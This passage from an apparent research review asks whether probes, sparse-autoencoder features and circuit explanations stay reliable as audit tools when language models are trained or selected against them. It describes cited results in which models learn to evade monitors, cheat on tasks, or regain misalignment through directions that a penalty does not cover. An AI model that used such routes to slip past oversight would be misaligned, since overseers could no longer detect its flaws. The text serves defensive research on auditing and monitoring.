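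They also found a trade-off similar to the one between demand and leakage. Monitors that revealed more to the model during training suppressed cheating more strongly, but the model evaded them more often. Even very accurate monitors could fail if their errors were systematic. Using these findings, the researchers designed monitors that reduced cheating on the chat and biography tasks from 70–100% to zero.

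Wehner and Fritz summarise stress tests of whether models can learn to evade probes. In these tests, models learned to evade plain linear probes, but probes that pool evidence over a response remained effective.

### Telling the three outcomes apart

In most of the successful experiments, the probe read a model other than the one being trained. Wehner and Fritz's probes scored the untrained model's responses, Prasad and colleagues' read a frozen copy, Papadatos and Freedman's read a reward model, and Cundy and Gleave's read the original model. These results support training with a probe on a frozen copy. They provide little evidence about rewarding a model according to its own changing activations, and even less about passing gradients through the probe.

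None of the experiments clearly showed the third outcome, in which new probes fail too. The closest result is the AUC of 0.770, which came from a run that didn't train on a probe. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models were small, the training runs were short, and most set-ups didn't reward the model for becoming unreadable. The experiments also didn't refit a probe a hundred times in one run, the practice most likely to produce the third outcome.

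The first outcome can also be hard to confirm, because a fully repaired model produces no bad responses on which to test a probe. An auditor can instead give the trained model old responses, some of them bad, and check whether a probe on its activations still separates the bad from the good. If it does, the model still represents the difference, as one would hope of a sound model. But recognising a lie in text it is given may not involve the same activations as telling one.

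The same difficulty affects recovery from the second outcome, because fitting a new probe requires correctly labelled examples of the trained model's own behaviour. A person or a classifier can label toxicity by reading the text, but the old probe may have been the only source of labels for lies that nobody can check. If so, the auditor cannot train a replacement once that probe stops working.

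## Whether sparse features capture enough to resist selection

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples, so an auditor can train one on any model. It also covers thousands of properties instead of one. Whether this wider coverage makes it harder to defeat depends on what the features leave out.

### How a dictionary learns its features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a list of strengths α, one per feature. The decoder then adds up the feature directions φ in those strengths to rebuild the vector:

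$$\alpha=\sigma\big(W(h-c)+b\big),\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i.$$

The function σ sets weak responses to zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions φ to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+S(\alpha),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and *S* is a penalty that grows with the number or total strength of the active features. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than the vector has entries could copy any activation exactly using some arbitrary mixture. Without the reconstruction term, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the encoder could invent sparse labels that don't preserve the activation. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the *k* strongest features for each token.

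This loss does not refer to human concepts. Researchers hope that the most compact way to copy a model's activations is with the model's own concepts.

One dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B computes about 131,000 features from a vector of only 4,096 numbers, so the features can't all be independent checks. This limits how much harder the dictionary is to evade than a probe, even though a flawed model would have to keep every feature that reveals the flaw inactive. If an auditor watches only 20 features, the activations can shift in at least 4,076 dimensions without changing the encoder's raw response for any of the 20. In a TopK dictionary with *k* set to 50, a model can also bring a feature to zero without weakening it, as long as 50 other features are stronger.

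Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the autoencoders were very good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler tools such as linear probes beat them at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. A sparse feature is therefore likely to start out as the weaker detector of a flaw the auditor can name, and its advantage is in finding flaws that nobody thought to look for.

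In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the sparse features active on preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, an open data set for preference training. From this they predicted, before any training, which groups of features would become more active in a model trained on the data. The predictions closely matched the actual changes (*R*² = 0.9). The method also uncovered examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety. Nobody had selected the data to make these features look clean, so the result is better evidence of how much a feature dictionary covers than of whether its features stay reliable under selection.

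### Choosing a robot's actions by its features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, tested direct selection on sparse features in Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot by generating short sequences of actions. The researchers first found features that tracked the task and its phases and, in a small pilot, were associated with success. Without retraining the model, they then generated candidate action sequences and had the robot carry out those with the highest feature-based reward.

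The chosen sequences scored much higher on this reward than random ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. In four test episodes, the unmodified model succeeded every time and the researchers' own sampling procedure succeeded three times. Choosing by sparse features succeeded once, no better than choosing sequences at random or by random features.

With only four episodes, choosing by features would have a 31% chance of succeeding at most once even if it worked half the time. The unmodified model's perfect record may also be misleading if the researchers picked those episodes because it could solve them. Random choice is the fairer comparison, and choosing by features showed no benefit over it.

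The study is still a useful warning because the features failed under mild pressure. The model's weights never changed, so its representations could not shift or become harder to detect. The features were associated with success when the robot acted normally, but they did not help in choosing among candidates. Auditors run the same risk if they find a feature that separates flawed from sound models and then choose the model that scores best on it. But a robot's success is a different target from a language model's honesty, and the study did not measure repair share.

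### What the dictionary doesn't reconstruct

Some of each activation vector is missing from the reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this remainder in dictionaries for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. If the remainder were random noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. In fact, a linear formula predicted about half of the error vector, with figures for individual dictionaries between 15% and 72%. Another predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. (These are shares of the error, not of the whole activation.)

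Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the part of the reconstruction error that no linear formula could predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. When the researchers replaced the model's true activation with the reconstruction, this part of the error lowered predictive accuracy in proportion to its size, so the model was evidently using it.

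Bigger dictionaries don't eliminate the reconstruction error, so under selection a flaw can still move into the part of the activations that the features don't capture. The error's usual size on each token is predictable, which helps the auditor a little because an unusually large error after retraining should stand out. But the flaw may move to other features instead, and then the error won't reveal it.

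### Features that fall silent

A feature can also fail to activate on something its name covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. Another feature, specific to "short", carried the first-letter information instead. Removing the first-letter direction from that feature eliminated its large effect on the model's spelling.

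They call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty causes it. Suppose a general property has direction *p* and a special case of it has direction *q*, at right angles and both of length 1. When the special case occurs, the activation is *p* + *q*. A dictionary with one feature for each needs two active features with a total strength of 2. If it replaces the special feature with the combined direction (*p* + *q*)/√2, a single feature of strength 1.41 reconstructs the activation just as well:

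$$p+q=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}.$$

The penalty is lower, so training prefers the second dictionary, in which the general feature is silent whenever the special case occurs.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. One was active 25% of the time, and another was active 5% of the time but only together with the first. The dictionary's feature for the first stayed inactive whenever the second was active, so it missed a fifth of its cases. When the artificial features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. In real language models, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, hundreds in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

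Suppose the general feature represents deception and the special case is deception about test results. A penalty on the general feature suppresses other lies but not lies about test results. Even if these were only a fifth of all lies before training, they could make up nearly all of them afterwards. The general feature misses these lies from the start, so training does not have to create the gap. The auditor can reduce the problem by also monitoring the specific features, but must find them first.

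Properties that always occur together also cause a problem because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If a model deceives people only when it represents being tested, a single feature may stand for both the deception and the representation of being tested. Retraining might then produce a model that deceives without representing being tested, and nobody could know in advance how the feature would respond.

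### Dictionaries that disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features across each pair and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. In smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Older dictionaries, trained with a penalty on the total strength of feature activations, were more consistent than TopK dictionaries, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations.

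A dictionary may lack a feature for a flaw by chance, and a developer who keeps the same dictionary through many rounds of retraining keeps selecting for models with flaws it has no features for. Using several dictionaries helps less than it would if features appeared in each one independently. If every feature in a Pythia dictionary had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in another, only about 1% would be missing from all of eight others. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some features evidently appear in almost every dictionary and many others in almost none, so an auditor can't count on a few extra dictionaries to find a rare one.

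### Penalising sparse features during training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a language model directly against sparse features. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice and tried to stop it from becoming harmful or deceptive on unrelated questions.

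The researchers compared the original model with a misaligned one and selected the 250 features whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most. From these, they kept 20 features whose directions induced misalignment when added to the original model's activations and reduced it when subtracted from the misaligned model's. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of the 20 moved in the misaligned direction relative to a frozen copy. Gradients passed through the encoder, so this was the strongest form of selection pressure.

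Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Across six kinds of bad advice, one fairly strong penalty setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average while raising incoherence by less than three percentage points.

The choice of features mattered more than their number. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, chosen without intervention tests, reduced it only partly. This supports testing whether a signal is causal before training on it. When the features were well chosen, their number also mattered, since misalignment fell sharply when the set grew to about 13.

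But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the training data), the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. A model trained for two epochs with a fairly moderate penalty gave misaligned answers 32% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40%, which came from one epoch with a different learning-rate schedule, but it is still high.

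The researchers then investigated how misalignment had returned despite the penalty. The dictionary still reconstructed the activations well, so an auditor monitoring reconstruction error would have had no warning. Misalignment also returned when they froze all the layers above the one the dictionary read, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the penalty. Replacing the activations at the dictionary's layer with the original model's, token by token, removed the misalignment. When they repeated their search on the retrained model, they found new features in the same dictionary that could steer its misalignment. Penalising both sets of features kept misalignment lower during long training. The most likely explanation is that the model used other directions in the same layer, which the first 20 features didn't cover.

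This resembles the case in which an old probe fails but a new one works. It also fits the easiest-path argument, though the easiest path depends on how long training lasts. In a short run, the model learned the narrow task without the wider misbehaviour, but with longer training it got round the penalty.

The comparison with other methods went against one of that argument's predictions. In short runs, penalising the features balanced safety and performance on the training task better than preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran this comparison themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully.

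### Removing a concept instead of penalising it

Concept ablation fine-tuning, the 2025 method that Nanda cites, deletes unwanted directions from the activations throughout training. The component along a deleted direction has no effect on the model's output at the layer where it is deleted, so the training loss does not push that component up or down, whereas a penalty on a feature's reading pushes the reading down. The reading should therefore be less distorted after ablation than after a penalty, although it can still drift as other parts of the model change.

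The flaw can still develop along directions that nobody removed, in which case the untouched feature would miss it. Nanda's cautious endorsement doesn't establish how long the effect lasts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't include an untouched feature in their comparison, so the return of misalignment in their experiment doesn't answer that question either.

Bhalla and colleagues describe a milder alternative, in which the developer subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

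$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y).$$

The score *s* for a response *y* to a prompt *x* can come from a sparse feature or a probe. Corrections based on this score were used to stop preference training from making a model overuse bold type, emoji, tables and similar formatting. Subtracting the score and leaving out the tokens responsible worked most consistently, though the results depended heavily on which detector supplied the score. Formatting is easy to count, so the effect of the corrections could be checked without trusting the features.

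These experiments measured behaviour. No published study seems to have retrained a language model until its sparse features looked clean and then measured how much less accurately those features separated flawed from sound behaviour. The 93% reduction is the drop in how often one model misbehaved after training designed to prevent the flaw, not the share of flawed models that training repaired.

### Training a new dictionary on the new model

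An auditor can replace the old dictionary with one trained on the retrained model. This should help if the flaw has moved to directions that the old dictionary reconstructed badly, and a feature that the old dictionary lacked by chance may appear in the new one. But as with secret probes, replacement does little about errors that all versions of the tool share. A new dictionary will also have feature absorption, and will probably reconstruct the same passages poorly.

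A new dictionary is also hard to compare with the old one. If the old dictionary had a feature for deception and the new one doesn't, the model may no longer represent deception in that way, or the new dictionary may have divided up the activations differently. On an unchanged Llama model, about 70% of features have no match in a second dictionary, so one missing feature is very weak evidence of repair.

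Starting the new dictionary from the old one's weights should reduce these differences, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous data release for a paper under review, describes a way to measure what remains. The researchers retrained a dictionary on activations from a frozen model and found that its features still moved. An auditor could run the same control and treat a difference between the old and new models' features as real only if it exceeds the movement in the control. The release is weak evidence about the size of this movement, but the control makes sense whatever the size.

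The results of fine-tuning also vary from run to run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which 146 sparse features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five runs with different random seeds. An auditor who retrains a model once and sees a suspicious feature disappear may be seeing only ordinary variation between runs.

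Training a new dictionary requires no labels, but even with a good one, an auditor needs some independent way to recognise deception to choose the features that indicate it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could repeat their search because they had a trusted original model, a retrained model they knew was misaligned, and questions that exposed its misbehaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw may have only the trusted model.

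## Whether circuit explanations stay true after retraining

A sparse feature can show that a model represents something without showing how the model uses it. A circuit explanation also traces the route from input to answer. Researchers test that route by intervening on the model, which makes them less likely to mistake a correlate for a cause. But the explanation describes one set of weights, so an auditor must check whether it still holds after retraining.

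### Finding and scoring a circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2, an early model, and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". To find such a circuit, researchers can pair each sentence with a corrupted version that has the same structure but three unrelated names. They run the model on the original sentence, replace the value on one edge of the model's computational graph with its value from the corrupted sentence, and measure how much the output changes. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) gives the usual rule, which is to delete an edge as non-critical if the change is smaller than a set threshold. Automated methods start at the output and work backwards through every edge, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

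Large models have too many edges to test each one in a separate run, so faster methods estimate the effects from gradients. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used the estimate

$$\Delta L\approx\left|(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla L(e_k)\right|,$$

where *e*_clean and *e*_corr are the edge's values on the original and the corrupted input, *L* is the loss, and the *e_k* are *m* = 5 points between the two values. The average is useful because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when replacing the value would matter.

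Researchers then score the circuit for faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour it reproduces when they overwrite everything outside it. In the example, they measure how much higher "Mary" scores than "John". If the gap is 4 in the whole model and 3 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. A high figure means that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on those prompts, but the model may have other ways to produce it.

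### Bypassed or removed

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium before and after training that made it less toxic. They studied individual neurons in the MLP layers, whose output is

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i\sigma(k_i^\top x)\,v_i.$$

The key vector *k_i* determines when neuron *i* is active, and the value vector *v_i* is what the neuron then adds to the activations. Lee and colleagues fitted a toxicity probe and looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Subtracting one of these vectors at the last layer reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

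Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic texts, which reduced toxicity to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, and their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons became less active. When the researchers multiplied seven of the key vectors by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them, which the trained model's ordinary outputs could not have shown. A stricter test would also scale the key vectors of seven unrelated neurons, to see how much of the rise comes from the scaling itself.

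A standard circuit search on the retrained model could easily miss the bypassed neurons too, because it keeps only components that affect the output on the test prompts, and neurons that barely activate on those prompts have little effect. An auditor therefore also needs the circuit from the flawed model, to check whether its components are still present in the retrained model and whether reactivating them brings the flaw back.

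Whether a bypass counts as a repair depends on what the model later encounters. If the flaw returns in use, the retraining didn't repair it, even if the audit found nothing. Lee and colleagues offer their result as an explanation of why unusual prompts or a little more fine-tuning can so easily undo safety training.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, partly dispute this account. They repeated the training on four models and tested how much of the reduction in toxicity came from the toxic neurons. For each model, they took the 256 neurons with value vectors closest to the toxicity probe and, in the model before DPO, set their activations to their post-DPO levels.

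| Model | Toxicity before training | With only the 256 neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 and only about 3% in Llama. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it. When they changed only neurons that had moved away, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in the other two models. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because they left out the neurons that had moved towards toxicity.

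Both studies find that DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost unchanged, but they disagree about how much those vectors explain. In the Llama experiment, all 256 suspicious neurons matched their levels in the safer model, yet toxicity was still 0.488. An audit of those neurons alone would have passed a model that was almost as toxic as the original.

### What fine-tuning keeps and what it changes

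In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit found in one model still works in its fine-tuned versions. The task was to remember which of seven boxes contains which object. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then ran the same heads without adjustment in three fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original circuit | Faithfulness |
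|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices only | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had almost zero accuracy, so the original circuit clearly survived. But it is less complete than its faithfulness scores suggest. Goat's accuracy is 16 points higher than Llama's, and the original circuit provides only 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. An auditor who kept using the original circuit would understand what the model could already do fairly well, but would have a poor account of what training had added.

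Wang and colleagues chose arithmetic tasks that the models did badly on before fine-tuning, and their circuits changed more. The set of components stayed similar, but the connections changed two to three times as much as the components did. Much of that ratio could arise because a connection survives only if the components at both ends do. If a circuit loses 10% of its components at random, about 19% of its connections disappear even if nothing else changes. The result still shows that a circuit's list of components can look stable when its connections have changed.

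Most of the circuits Wang and colleagues found before fine-tuning were over 80% faithful, even though the models were usually wrong. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. A high score after retraining therefore does not show whether that behaviour is acceptable.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how easily a comparison can make two circuits look alike. Sheng and Fu trained models to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' top ten attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties in score, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The overlap between connections was sometimes close to that of random circuits.

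Suppose each circuit has ten heads, but only four heads in each model have distinct scores, so tied heads fill the other six places. A rule that breaks ties by taking the first heads on the list will choose the same six in both models. The two circuits then share six of their ten heads, even if the four heads with distinct scores are all different.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that larger models tend to form more stable circuits during their initial training, with fewer abrupt changes in which components belong to the circuit. This may make larger models easier to follow over time. But none of these studies rewarded the model for changing its circuit, so they only show the effect of ordinary training. A penalty on the circuit itself might have a much larger effect.

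### Several circuits for one behaviour

A penalised model is more likely to switch to another route if it already has several. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

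The number of such explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 when the hidden layers had two neurons each to 910,000 when they had five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was unused. Language models do many tasks, so the problem may be milder in them than their size suggests. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a circuit can easily match it by accident.

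Méloux and colleagues discuss the argument that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control a model's behaviour. That standard is enough for an audit if all the faithful circuits lead to the same verdict. But if 80 of the 85 circuits contained a suspicious connection and five didn't, a developer could report one of the five and truthfully call it perfectly faithful.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the finding to language models. Its method finds a circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing its edges. This produces several largely separate circuits that each perform the same task. According to the paper, these circuits are already active when the model runs normally and aren't just backups. That weakens the argument that circuits should outlast probes because training takes a long time to build a new circuit. If a second route to the flawed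 behaviour already exists, training only has to strengthen it. However, a search over so many possible subgraphs may also find some that reproduce the behaviour without being how the model normally produces it.

### Scores that depend on the test

The faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices, including whether to overwrite whole components or single edges, and whether to replace a value with zero, an average or its value on another prompt. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination. The original study of the "John and Mary" circuit reported a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the method, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability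 than the correct one.

A circuit's faithfulness score can depend even on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the whole model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and by 1. The circuit's faithfulness is 98% if researchers average the margins across prompts before dividing the circuit's by the model's, but 538% if they divide first and then average.

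Some of these differences would remain even with better practice. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that people had written as programs, so the true computation was known. In one, an edge carries only information about the position of each word. The edge belongs to the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys that information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another prompt, which leaves the information intact. They conclude that the replacement method is part of the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit.

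Scores also vary from prompt to prompt. For the "John and Mary" circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that the score for a single prompt can rise and fall repeatedly as the circuit grows, and recommends scoring many prompts together. Those averages may not carry over to other wording. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one GPT-2 circuit scored 0.07 on sentences about two people and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit was hardly faithful even on the two-person sentences, so the drop may partly reflect a poor search method.

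Choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness score doesn't reliably give the best circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, on data that the search hadn't used. The more faithful circuit was the worse one in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing by faithfulness is still much better than guessing, but part of the top circuit's lead will be luck, as with any noisy measure.

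### Prompts without a readable graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model reached its answer to one prompt. In a 2025 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers wrote that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlighted were successes. They also reported that their methods can sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that a model's answers don't show.

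A tool that produces readable graphs for a quarter of prompts can still find flaws. If a model deceives people on 20 of the audit's prompts, and the graphs for those prompts are as likely to be readable as any others, the chance that all 20 are unreadable is only 0.3%. But the graphs for deceptive answers may well be the hardest to read, and retraining until the audit finds no flaws favours models where this is the case.

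If an auditor counts an unreadable attribution graph as clean, a model can pass because its reasoning has become harder to follow. Counting it as a failure is safer, but the audit would then reject even a sound model on about three quarters of the prompts. For now, attribution graphs are therefore better suited to looking for flaws than to certifying that a model has none.

### Whether the detail protects the audit

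A circuit explanation makes some false clean results less likely because it can reveal a bypassed mechanism, as it did in GPT-2. A probe score alone would not reveal this. But each additional detail in the explanation requires a decision about how to draw, test or compare the graph, and someone who wants a clean result can exploit those decisions.

The examples Miller and colleagues give for their six choices can be combined in 384 ways. Not all of these make sense together, but an analyst who picks freely among them could apply up to 8.6 bits of selection without changing the model. In the first section's example, a flawed model passes the audit 10% of the time. If an analyst tries eight versions of the test and reports the cleanest result, and the versions err independently, a flawed model passes 57% of the time. The evidence from a clean result then falls from 3.2 bits to about 0.8. Real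 versions of a test share many errors, so the loss would usually be smaller. An auditor can avoid this loss by choosing the prompts, the replacement method and the threshold before seeing the retrained model.

This matters more when the search for circuits is automated. *MechRL* (2026) trains AI agents to find circuits by rewarding them for faithfulness, and warns that a circuit can score well merely because the agent has exploited the reward. So it also checks whether the circuit contains the components that people had already identified, whether removing it from the full model destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does as well. An auditor can use the last two checks on any behaviour they can elicit. The first requires a trusted circuit from earlier work, which an auditor looking for a hidden flaw will rarely have.

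These are all ways of selecting the explanation, not the model. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that selects or trains a model against a circuit-level audit and then checks whether the flaw remains. The closest is *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains a model so that a smaller circuit is enough to produce a chosen behaviour, while trying to preserve its performance on that task and its general ability. The method aims to make the model easier to explain and does not penalise suspicious circuits. But it relies on training being able to change the circuit while the behaviour stays the same, which would make a circuit audit unreliable when models are selected or trained against it.

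The experiment still needed would take a model with a visible flaw, penalise the circuit edges that produce it, then measure the behaviour and search for a new circuit. In the closest result so far, training against sparse features led misalignment to return through other directions in the same layer. Language models seem able to produce the same behaviour in several ways, so penalising one small circuit will probably fail similarly. The experiment could also test whether circuits that many tasks rely on last longer, as the easiest-path argument implies.

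## Whether several checks together are harder to pass

If a model can produce the same flawed behaviour in several ways, an auditor will want more than one signal. If ten checks err independently and a flawed model passes each one 10% of the time, it passes all ten once in ten billion tries on average. Getting it past them by luck would take about 33 bits of selection.

But sound models have to pass all ten checks too. If 95% of sound models pass each check, only 60% pass all ten, and the developer will needlessly retrain the rest. Checks built for the same model also rarely err independently.

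### Passing every check and lowering an average

Suppose an auditor averages *n* scores, each with variance σ² and each pair with correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big),$$

because the sum contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. An average of *m* independent scores would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent scores that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

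$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.5, ten scores are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

The pairwise correlation between checks doesn't determine how often all ten miss the same flawed model. The formula that equates the ten checks with 1.8 independent ones describes the noise in their average, so it can't be used to infer that a flawed model passes all ten about 1.5% of the time. In each row of the table, a flawed model passes any single check 10% of the time.

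| How the ten checks err | Chance that a flawed model passes all ten |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion |
| Normally distributed scores with pairwise correlation 0.5 | 1 in 620 |
| All ten miss the same 5% of flawed models and otherwise err independently | 1 in 20 |
| Always together | 1 in 10 |

The result in the third row is about thirty times worse than in the second, even though the correlation between any two checks' verdicts is similar, at 0.47. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would miss the same 5%. Selection makes this more serious. If a developer retrains until all ten checks are clean but the flaw isn't repaired, the final model is likely to come from that 5%.

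The best way to combine scores depends on whether models have been selected against them. Suppose an auditor has ten normally distributed scores with pairwise correlation 0.5, and each check alone misses 10% of flawed models and flags 5% of sound ones. If the auditor limits total false alarms to at most 5% of sound models, averaging the scores misses 1.1% of flawed models. Flagging a model when any one score is too high misses 3.8%, because each threshold has to be higher to avoid false alarms.

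Averaging is therefore better for models that nobody has selected, but it is easier to game. In this example, training can get a typical flawed model past the average by lowering one score by 17 standard deviations and leaving the other nine unchanged. A shift that large would never happen by chance, but training with gradients through a probe might produce it. If every score has to pass, the other nine still flag the model. An auditor who prefers to average can limit how much any one score counts.

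### What makes checks fail together

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz report that the weight vectors of their ten toxicity probes had an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.25. They take this as a sign that the probes are less likely to share failures.

That is probably too optimistic. Each probe learned from a different set of 500 responses, so random sampling errors should partly cancel out. But the same text classifier labelled all the responses. If it consistently labels sarcastic insults as harmless, all ten probes will learn to do so too.

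All ten probes also read the same layer, so one change in the activations can lower all their scores. Suppose the ten weight vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.25. Moving the activations one unit against a single probe's vector lowers that probe's score by 1, while moving them one unit against the average direction lowers all ten scores by 0.57. Lowering all ten scores by 1 therefore takes a shift 1.75 times as large as lowering one. The square of 1.75 is 3.1, which is the value the formula for *m* gives for ten scores if ρ is the cosine similarity. Evading an unlimited number of such probes would take a shift only twice as large as evading one.

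Probes at different layers would avoid some of this overlap. They would still fail together if they are all designed to detect concepts represented as directions and the model represents the flaw in some other form. Checks can also fail together because they use the same test prompts. If none of those prompts triggers the flaw, every tool that reads activations on them may give a clean result.

A probe, a sparse dictionary and a circuit explanation built on the same activations are probably not three separate checks. Before the encoder sets weak responses to zero, a sparse feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activations, like a probe's score. A sparse feature is in effect a linear probe that researchers obtained without labels. If the circuit's nodes are features from the same dictionary, the circuit also lacks anything missing from the dictionary.

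The three tools still don't share all their errors. Bad labels affect the probe and absorption affects the dictionary, but neither problem affects both. A circuit explanation would be more independent of the other two tools if its nodes were attention heads and MLP layers.

An auditor can test two tools on models with known flaws and count how many models both tools miss. Suppose that, out of 100 such models, a probe misses 10 and a dictionary misses 30. If their errors are independent, about three models should get past both tools. If nine do, the dictionary has caught only one of the 10 models that the probe missed. The auditor should repeat this test on models trained against the probe, because that training may produce flaws that both tools miss.

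### Audits of models with planted flaws

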